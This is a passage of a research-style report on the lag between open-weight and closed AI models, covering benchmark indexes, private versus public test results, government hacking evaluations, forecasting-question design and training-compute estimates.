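# Leading indicators and forecasting questions on whether open-weight AI models will match closed ones

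## What parity means and what makes an indicator a leading one

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access through a website or programming interface, or give outsiders no access at all. The best closed models come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of the best open-weight ones now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

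Open-weight models trail closed ones by four months in general ability, as of May 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking, as of October, according to the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. People who want to know early whether that lag will close can watch things that change before the models do, such as the computing power that developers buy. They can also consult forecasts on questions with a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. Both approaches need exact terms, but the terms usually used in this field are loose.

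### Open-weight, open-source and closed

"Open-source" is the most misleading term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defines open-source AI as requiring developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models come with the parameters but not the rest, yet people still call them open-source. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026 it switched to "open weight" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which applies the term to any model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. So when the title of a forecasting question mentions "open-source AI", its author usually means open-weight models. Under OSI's definition,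 the question would exclude DeepSeek's flagship models and leave few serious competitors to closed models.

Epoch AI has separate licence labels for "open weights (unrestricted)" and "open weights (restricted use)", and Moonshot has had models under both. Both kinds count as open-weight here, though a question writer may decide otherwise.

The date matters too. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until the weights were published, K3 was a closed model.

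The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. "Released" also needs a definition. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it to selected organisations on 7 April. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) uses the April date in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Using the February date would add six weeks to any gap measured from that model.

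Parity means that the best open-weight model equals the best closed one on a stated measure at a stated date. Nobody can check a claim of parity that doesn't name the measure. In the week of its launch, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. On the Artificial Analysis Index, a weighted average of benchmarks, it came third, behind the same two models. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, scaling01 found it still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

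### Three gaps

Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, 110 in May and 120 in September, and in October an open-weight model scores 110.

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model. In this example it is five months, from May to October. The score gap is the difference in points on one date, which is 10 here. The forward-looking gap is how long an open-weight model will take to reach today's closed frontier of 120, and it remains unknown until one does.

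Writers who give "the gap" as a single number of months usually mean the backward-looking gap, since the forward-looking one is a forecast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the backward-looking gap as D − T, where D is the release date of an open-weight model with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

In the same example, nobody releases another model until the following January, when a closed model scores 140. In February, an open-weight model scores 120.

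| Month | Best closed | Best open-weight | Score gap | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 120 | 110 | 10 points | 5 months |
| December | 120 | 110 | 10 points | 7 months |
| January | 140 | 110 | 30 points | 8 months |
| February | 140 | 120 | 20 points | 5 months |

Open-weight models are five months behind in both October and February, but the score gap has doubled because closed models improved twice as fast over the second five-month period. The score gap equals the lag multiplied by the average speed of closed progress during it. One commentator can therefore correctly report that the gap has doubled, measured in score, and another that it has not changed, measured in months.

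The Artificial Analysis Index runs from 0 to 100, so the gap between open and closed models' scores has to shrink as both near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits statistically to scores from many benchmarks, has no ceiling and so avoids this distortion.

The table includes December and January to show how the backward-looking gap changes between releases. The gap grows by a month every month until a new open-weight model appears, then falls. The formula above avoids this effect by measuring only on release days. A forecasting question about the gap on 31 December doesn't avoid it, so the answer may depend on whether a laboratory releases a model before or after the holidays.

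In February we can also finally measure September's forward-looking gap, which was five months. It covers the same period as February's backward-looking gap but is dated to the start of that period instead of the end.

Real scores rarely match exactly. If the October model had scored 113, the formula would give a gap of one month, because the first closed model to score at least 113 came out in September. Counting from the last closed model to score below 113, which came out in May, would give five months. scaling01 reports both figures, along with the distance between two fitted trend lines, which is smoother but can hide a sudden break in the trend.

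The formula can also show a lag when the models are at parity. If an open-weight model had scored 120 in November, the score gap would have been zero, which is parity by definition. The formula would still have given a lag of two months, because a closed model reached that score in September. Open-weight developers could repeatedly reach parity between closed releases without ever taking the lead.

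For planning, the main weakness of the backward-looking gap is that a recent jump in the top score does not affect it. If the September model had scored 150 instead of 120, October's backward-looking gap would still be five months. Something like this happened in 2026. That July, scaling01 compared Chinese with American models on the ECI and put the backward-looking gap for K3 at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but projected that Chinese models would need about 11 months from April (range roughly 9 to 14) to match Mythos Preview.

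Policymakers mostly need the second kind of number, because they want to know how long a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, will stay behind a developer's access controls before anyone can download it. AISI calls that interval preparation time for cyber defenders. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and points out that a clearer forecast lengthens it because defenders can start sooner. Lawfare has applied the idea to patching, which is slow because developers must test every fix before they ship it.

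These readers usually get the backward-looking figure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments, gave a lag of less than a year, and Axios described American policymakers taking comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported that an AISI official spoke of five to seven months in June 2026, when financial regulators were asking for more information about frontier AI. AISI itself warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

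### Leading, coincident and lagging signs

Economists have long sorted statistics by when they change direction relative to the economy. In The Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project*, the leading index has historically turned before the economy as a whole, the coincident index turns at about the same time, and the lagging index turns afterwards. AI indicators can be sorted the same way, by whether they change before, with, or after the capability gap between open-weight and closed models.

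Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a leading indicator because a developer needs chips to run experiments, and needs to run experiments before it can train a flagship model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as "compute-poor". In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, combined. Hiring should also be a leading indicator, since researchers join a laboratory well before the models they build come out.

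Benchmark scores are coincident. They are the gap, as nearly as anyone can measure it.

Adoption lags capability and also depends on other things. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) attributes the shift largely to price, because most corporate work does not require the smartest model. Adoption can also come long after open-weight models first attract attention. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that made news in January 2025, whereas the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

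A leading indicator must change before the gap between open-weight and closed models does, and it must change differently depending on whether the gap will close or widen.

The first test is harder to meet than it looks, because outsiders have to be able to see the movement in time. A training run starts months before the model appears, but if the developer discloses the run's size only in the paper that accompanies the model, outsiders get no advance warning. Victor Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, lists prompt publication among six criteria for judging an economic indicator, along with consistent timing and few false signals.

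Most candidate indicators fail the second test. Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter from a CIA book on how intelligence analysts reason, illustrates the problem with a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. Similarly, news that an open-weight developer has doubled its compute is equally consistent with the gap closing and with closed developers having tripled theirs. Telling these cases apart requires the ratio between the two sides, not just the open-weight figure. A hiring spree is just as ambiguous when the whole industry is hiring.

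Heuer also tells analysts to ask what they should be seeing if a hypothesis were true, and to treat the absence of those signs as evidence against it. If an open-weight model were going to match closed models within a year through scale alone, someone should already be assembling the chips to train it. If no one has reported such a project, that makes the hypothesis less likely, but only to the extent that outsiders could expect to notice it.

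Even an indicator that passes both tests will sometimes mislead. The Conference Board says false signals are inevitable with its own index, and Zarnowitz argues for watching several different series at once, because the one that works best depends on what is driving events at the time. Three estimates of the same training run count as only one indicator, since they all measure the same thing.

### How a forecasting question works

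A forecasting question names an event and a deadline, and its resolution criteria specify how the answer will be decided. Forecasters reply with a probability. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the most common form is "Will X happen by Y?" Other questions ask for a date or a quantity, and forecasters spread their probability over a range. Metaculus publishes the median forecast, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. In a prediction market, the probability comes from trading. If a share that pays one dollar when the event happens sells for 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30%.

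Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. The background text on a question's page does not override them, and a forecaster who misreads them gets a bad score even if they understand AI well. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend that question writers check whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event had happened, a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

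"Will open-source AI catch up with closed AI by the end of 2027?" fails that test. A better version is "On 31 December 2027, will the highest ECI score that Epoch AI lists for a model with downloadable weights equal or exceed the highest it lists for a closed model?" Whoever writes the question still has to say whether a restrictive licence disqualifies a model, how to treat weights that a company has promised but not posted, and which source to use if Epoch AI stops publishing the index.

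When a question's terms don't cover what happened, Metaculus may annul the question, which means closing it without an answer and scoring no one. It uses a separate outcome, "Ambiguous", when the question was clear but the facts were not.

A conditional pair ties forecasts directly to a leading indicator. Forecasters give the probability of one event twice, first supposing that an earlier event happens and then supposing that it does not. The later event might be parity by the end of 2027, and the earlier one an open-weight training run above a stated size by the middle of that year. Once the earlier event is resolved, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not come about and scores the other. If forecasters give the same probability on both branches, they do not consider the training run a sign of whether parity will arrive by the end of 2027.

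## How large the gap is on public and private tests

In 2026, analysts estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by between about one month and about ten. Most of that range comes from the choice of tests, and some comes from how analysts convert scores into months. Open-weight models do best on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, and worst on held-out benchmarks, whose questions the evaluator keeps private.

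### How the ECI works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The ECI can compare models across a much wider range of ability because it combines 41 benchmarks of different difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. Each benchmark also has a slope, a. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1:

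expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is one half. So a benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability near that point.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. A model at 190 should score 98%, and another ten ECI points would add only about one percentage point. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 would score 95%. The benchmark would then separate models near 150 very well, but it would be almost useless for comparing models much stronger than 160.

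Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope from existing benchmark scores, because they can't be observed directly. It fits all models and benchmarks at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks let Epoch compare how hard those benchmarks are. If the same models score 80% on test A and 20% on test B, then B is harder, and a model with a decent score on B gets a high ECI even if nobody has run it on A.

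The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so its predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by ten points. They would also stay the same if the whole scale were stretched and every slope flattened by the same factor. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI rates only models that have scores on at least four benchmarks.

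Giving each model a single ECI score assumes that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at everything, which is only roughly true. A model that scores 155 overall might do as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160 but worse elsewhere. An open-weight model that specialises in coding could match the best closed models at coding and still appear months behind on the ECI.

The scores also change after publication, because each new result alters the whole fit. Epoch AI listed Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 134.8 in October 2025 and at 140.6 in May 2026, a revision of almost six points on a scale where the gap between open-weight and closed models is about eight. Scores at the top of the scale are the least reliable. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models do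 well on them yet and most scores sit on the flat bottom of the curve.

### Four months or six

The May 2026 estimate of four months averages the daily gap from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by then and found the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better. The gap for that day was the time since that date.

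Epoch AI used a method called the bootstrap to decide what counts as "significantly better". An ECI is an estimate that would change if the benchmark results were slightly different. To account for this, Epoch AI drew a new set of results at random from the real set, with replacement, so some results appeared more than once and others not at all. It then refitted the index to the new set and repeated the process. Within each resample, it compared the open-weight model with every past leader. Both scores came from the same refit, so a quirk in the data that raised both would cancel out. If the open-weight model scored higher than a leader in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treated it as having caught up with that leader.

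The average score gap, which needs no such rule, was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The 5% rule is lenient, because an open-weight model that loses to a past leader in 94 resamples out of 100 still counts as having caught up. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But K2.6's uncertainty interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could easily beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of resamples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

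The lenient rule also makes the lag look shorter when open-weight models are poorly measured. If a model has been tested on fewer benchmarks, its ECI is less certain, so it can plausibly have matched more past leaders. Six months is the better starting point for most forecasting questions, because comparing two published scores doesn't account for their uncertainty.

The score gap also supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals roughly six to nine months.

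In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and a score gap of about 7 points. Comparing this with the May estimate doesn't show that the gap widened over the winter, because the October figure averages almost three years, from January 2023, while the May figure averages five months. The points are even harder to compare because the scale changed between the two estimates. In October, Epoch AI likened the 7-point gap to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were then about six points apart in its table. In the May table, they are less than three points apart.

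Epoch AI suspects its estimate is too low. Closed developers hold back some of their strongest models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on the public ones that make up much of the index.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Index in July 2026, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The next-highest open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, but lost to Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. From those intervals, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind closed models.

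Open-weight models have been close behind closed ones on this index for some time. In June 2026, yaroslavvb measured the lag for each of the 23 models that had set a new open-weight record on it. The lags ranged from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

On the ECI, K3 looked much weaker. scaling01 fitted a preliminary score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from Epoch AI's first results and some of Moonshot's own. That placed K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. In Epoch AI's May table, though, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 155.9, just above K3, which would raise the low end of the lag to 5.3 months.

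The two indexes emphasize different things. Artificial Analysis chooses its benchmarks and weights by hand, and scaling01 found that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total. K3 is very good at both. The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that are hard and separate models well. It also includes difficult mathematics, where K3 was well behind.

scaling01 also made a conversion between the indexes that helps to size the disagreement. Judging by models with scores on both, a model with K3's result on the Artificial Analysis Index should have an ECI of about 158.3, though the 80% interval was wide, at 154.5 to 162.0. In the May table, that would put K3 level with GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old. So even if K3 had done as well on the ECI's benchmarks as on Artificial Analysis's, it would have been nearly three months behind. The other two months or so arise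 because it did worse.

scaling01 compared Chinese models with American ones, not open-weight models with closed ones. The trailing group therefore includes closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and excludes American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. This barely affects K3's figures, because K3 was both the best Chinese model and about to become the best open-weight one, while the American leaders were all closed. It matters more for trend lines, which depend on every model in each group. Measuring the lag to the planned release of K3's weights instead of to its launch would add 11 days.

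The ECI result fits better with the opinions of people who used the model. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. He also complained that Moonshot ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically takes far more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) than Fable 5 or Sol use in similar tests. But heavier spending than Sol's does not explain K3's position on the Artificial Analysis Index, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 cost $0.94 per task and Sol cost $1.04.

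By August, the scores on the Artificial Analysis Index were even closer. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 tied with K3 at 60, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. In July, K3 had scored 57 and Sol 59, so Artificial Analysis had presumably revised the index or rerun the tests. The gap between K3 and Sol shrank from two points to one without either developer releasing anything new.

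None of these general-ability estimates includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest closed models at the start of December 2026. Including them would increase the score gap for K3 and GLM-5.3 but would not change the backward-looking gap.

### Private tests of general ability

Open-weight models lag closed ones by about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. One way to measure the lag is to mark each benchmark at every 5% of the score range and record when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each mark. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Across 17 benchmarks with about 110 usable marks in total, this method gave a lag in spring 2026 of 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight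 private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

These lags are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's four months. A new open-weight model that makes a big jump passes several marks at once, and closed models may have passed the lowest of them long before. Kimi K2.5, for example, passed one mark ten months after a closed model did, although it was less than ten months behind overall. Such delays inflate both lags, so the difference between them is more reliable than either one.

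The data have other flaws. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves, and some benchmarks left out important models, so choosing which scores to keep took judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those choices, and people overruled some of them.

The growth in the gap since January 2025 seems to contradict the Artificial Analysis Index, where the lag fell from almost ten months to between two and three and a half months. This is partly because the Artificial Analysis figure starts from DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024 without the step-by-step reasoning that o1-preview had introduced. R1 came out less than a month later with that reasoning, so the gap may well have grown since R1 even though it has shrunk since V3.

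American government tests offer a cleaner comparison, because one evaluator runs all the models on the same tasks. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, and kept one of them, PortBench, entirely private. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. CAISI also used the "semi-private" questions from ARC-AGI-2, which are abstract puzzles that only a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

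CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI did. It fitted a difficulty to each question instead of each benchmark, gave all questions the same slope, and weighted the five subjects equally. On the resulting scale, a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With its 460-point lead over V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

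CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two sets of results agree fairly well on similar benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It did much worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

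In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released on 16 June, about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months. The drop from eight months to six looks like progress, but the July results include no abstract-reasoning test, and V4 Pro had done badly on the one in the earlier evaluation. The individual scores are more informative:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
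|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | Public | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 32 |

In software engineering, GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. A ceiling on scores can't explain the difference, because the gap also widens when measured in odds. GPT-5.5's odds of passing were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and five times on PortBench. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

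### Hacking tests

Hacking is the only skill that three separate groups have measured in depth. One of the two kinds of test used by AISI, the British institute, was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suited a person with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest needed more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

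The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months combines the results from both kinds of test. V4 Pro did worse on the range than that figure implies, because it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

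AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the gap there has narrowed. It treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few ranges and partly because a model can stall on a long task for lack of persistence rather than hacking skill.

CAISI reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2, rating it about equal in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In a later joint test by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 never ran code of its choosing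 on the target. The best closed models did so on 20 of 41 flaws on average. The institutes did not give a lag in months, and they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how Epoch AI built the index in June from about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index and was six to seven months behind closed models. By contrast, Z.ai had reported that in its own tests GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, the best score on the benchmark and slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

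In September, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning rather than hacking. Models in the test answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag on the narrower independent tests from that autumn is therefore close to Epoch AI's stricter figure for general ability.

### What the difference between public and private scores indicates

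The difference between public and private results is a useful indicator. If open-weight developers train more heavily on benchmark questions, or on tasks chosen to resemble them, their models will gain on public tests without gaining as much ability. Both Epoch AI and the private test results suggest this happens, so a claim of parity based on public scores deserves little weight until someone has tested the models on held-out questions. A forecasting question that relies on a public index could also resolve in favour of parity while open-weight models are still months behind on private tests.

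But some of the difference has other causes. People who run private benchmarks are often unwilling to use a Chinese developer's own service, because that would give the developer the questions. Instead, they use the open-weight model through a third-party host that promises not to keep data, and some hosts run models badly because of software bugs or wrong settings. Faulty hosting would lower open-weight scores mostly on private tests and make the gap there look larger than it is.

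CAISI's results are the best answer to this objection. CAISI downloaded the weights of both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It still found a large gap on PortBench. The reproduction check used science and mathematics questions, so it could have missed a fault that only affects long programming sessions. Small details of the set-up also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and AISI says that its own methods probably underestimate open-weight models slightly. Errors of that size could reduce some estimates of the gap by a month or two, but they are much too small to explain a gap of 36 points.

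Private tests can also favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and anyone testing a closed model on ARC-AGI has to send the questions to the model developer's servers. If developers of closed models benefited from this access, their models would reach each score earlier and open models would appear to lag further behind.

The gap also depends on the kind of task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are both closed models, but Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. PortBench evidently tests something that SWE-bench Verified does not, and open-weight models may be weak at it. Results on the hacking test CTF-Archive also suggest that the task matters, since GLM-5.2 was 31 points behind GPT-5.5 there even though the questions are public.

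For these reasons, the change in the gap over time is more informative than its size on one date, provided that the same evaluator uses the same tests. Between V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2 in June, the best open-weight score rose by 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, while GLM-5.2 scored 2.1 points lower than V4 Pro on PortBench. Both changes are within the margin of error. If the public score keeps rising over the next few releases and the PortBench score stays near 42, open-weight developers are mostly getting better at public tests. A score of 60 on PortBench would be much stronger evidence that they are catching up, because it would match Opus 4.6's score in CAISI's spring evaluation.

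## Training compute of the largest open-weight models

In theory, training compute should change before benchmark scores do. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that big closed training runs in 2025 used roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute as the leading open-weight runs. That difference fits the capability gap fairly well over several years but has predicted it poorly over a few months. Outsiders also usually learn how big a run was only when the model is released.

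### Estimating a run from two numbers

Many open-weight developers publish the size of their model and the amount of text they trained it on. Those two numbers are enough for a rough estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

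Only active parameters count. Most large models now consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use just a few of them on any one token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the model, gives 32 billion active parameters out of a total of 1 trillion, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. So the estimate is:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The usual approximation puts training compute at 3.0e24 FLOP. Using total parameters instead of active parameters would give 9.3e25, which is 31 times as high. This mistake is easy to make because headlines about new models nearly always give the total.

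*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 9.7e24 FLOP for this model. Epoch AI lists the same figure, so its estimate evidently includes almost no compute for post-training.

That later work can take a lot of compute. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The model has to generate every attempt it learns from, and none of this text is in the published token count. Moonshot ran K3's reinforcement learning on agent tasks inside 51 million sandboxes (small isolated virtual machines), according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist version of V4 for each of several subjects, then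 combined the specialists into one model. The formula also leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the compute used to have models write training data.

### Open-weight and closed runs compared

Closed developers rarely publish either number, so estimates for their models are much less reliable. Epoch AI labels each of its compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Its estimates for GPT-5 (6.6e25) and xAI's Grok 4 (5.0e26), two closed models from the summer of 2025, are both speculative. The last two columns show how many times more compute these models used than each open-weight model.

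| Open-weight model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Label | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Confident | 1.7× | 13× |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | Confident | 20× | 150× |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9e24 | Confident | 13× | 100× |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | Likely | 11× | 86× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7e24 | Likely | 7× | 52× |

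If the GPT-5 estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, GPT-5 used between 4 and 34 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The Grok 4 ratios are no more certain. But the estimates for two other closed models, Grok 3 (3.5e26) and GPT-4.5 (3.8e26), are labeled "likely", and each model used over 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek V3, so there is clearly some gap.

The table compares successively newer open-weight models with the same closed models, so the falling ratios don't show that open-weight developers are catching up. A fair comparison would set V4 Pro against the closed models of spring 2026, but Epoch AI lists no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

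The size of an open-weight training run also depends on what the developer wants to give away. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, so a shortage of chips clearly did not limit the open model's size.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, still appears to have used the most training compute of any open-weight model with a solid estimate. V4 Pro used about a quarter as much. Llama was a dense model, so it used all 405 billion parameters for every token, and developers have since found designs that need much less compute. Kimi K2.5 scores 19 points higher than Llama on the ECI and was trained with less than a sixth of the compute.

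Kimi K3 may have broken Llama's record. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. A detailed summary of the technical report by arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, has no token count, so any estimate has to cover a range:

| Assumption about K3's training data | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7e24 |
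| Same number of tokens as V4 Pro | 33 trillion | 2.1e25 |
| Same tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1e25 |
| Same tokens per active parameter as V4 Pro | 70 trillion | 4.4e25 |

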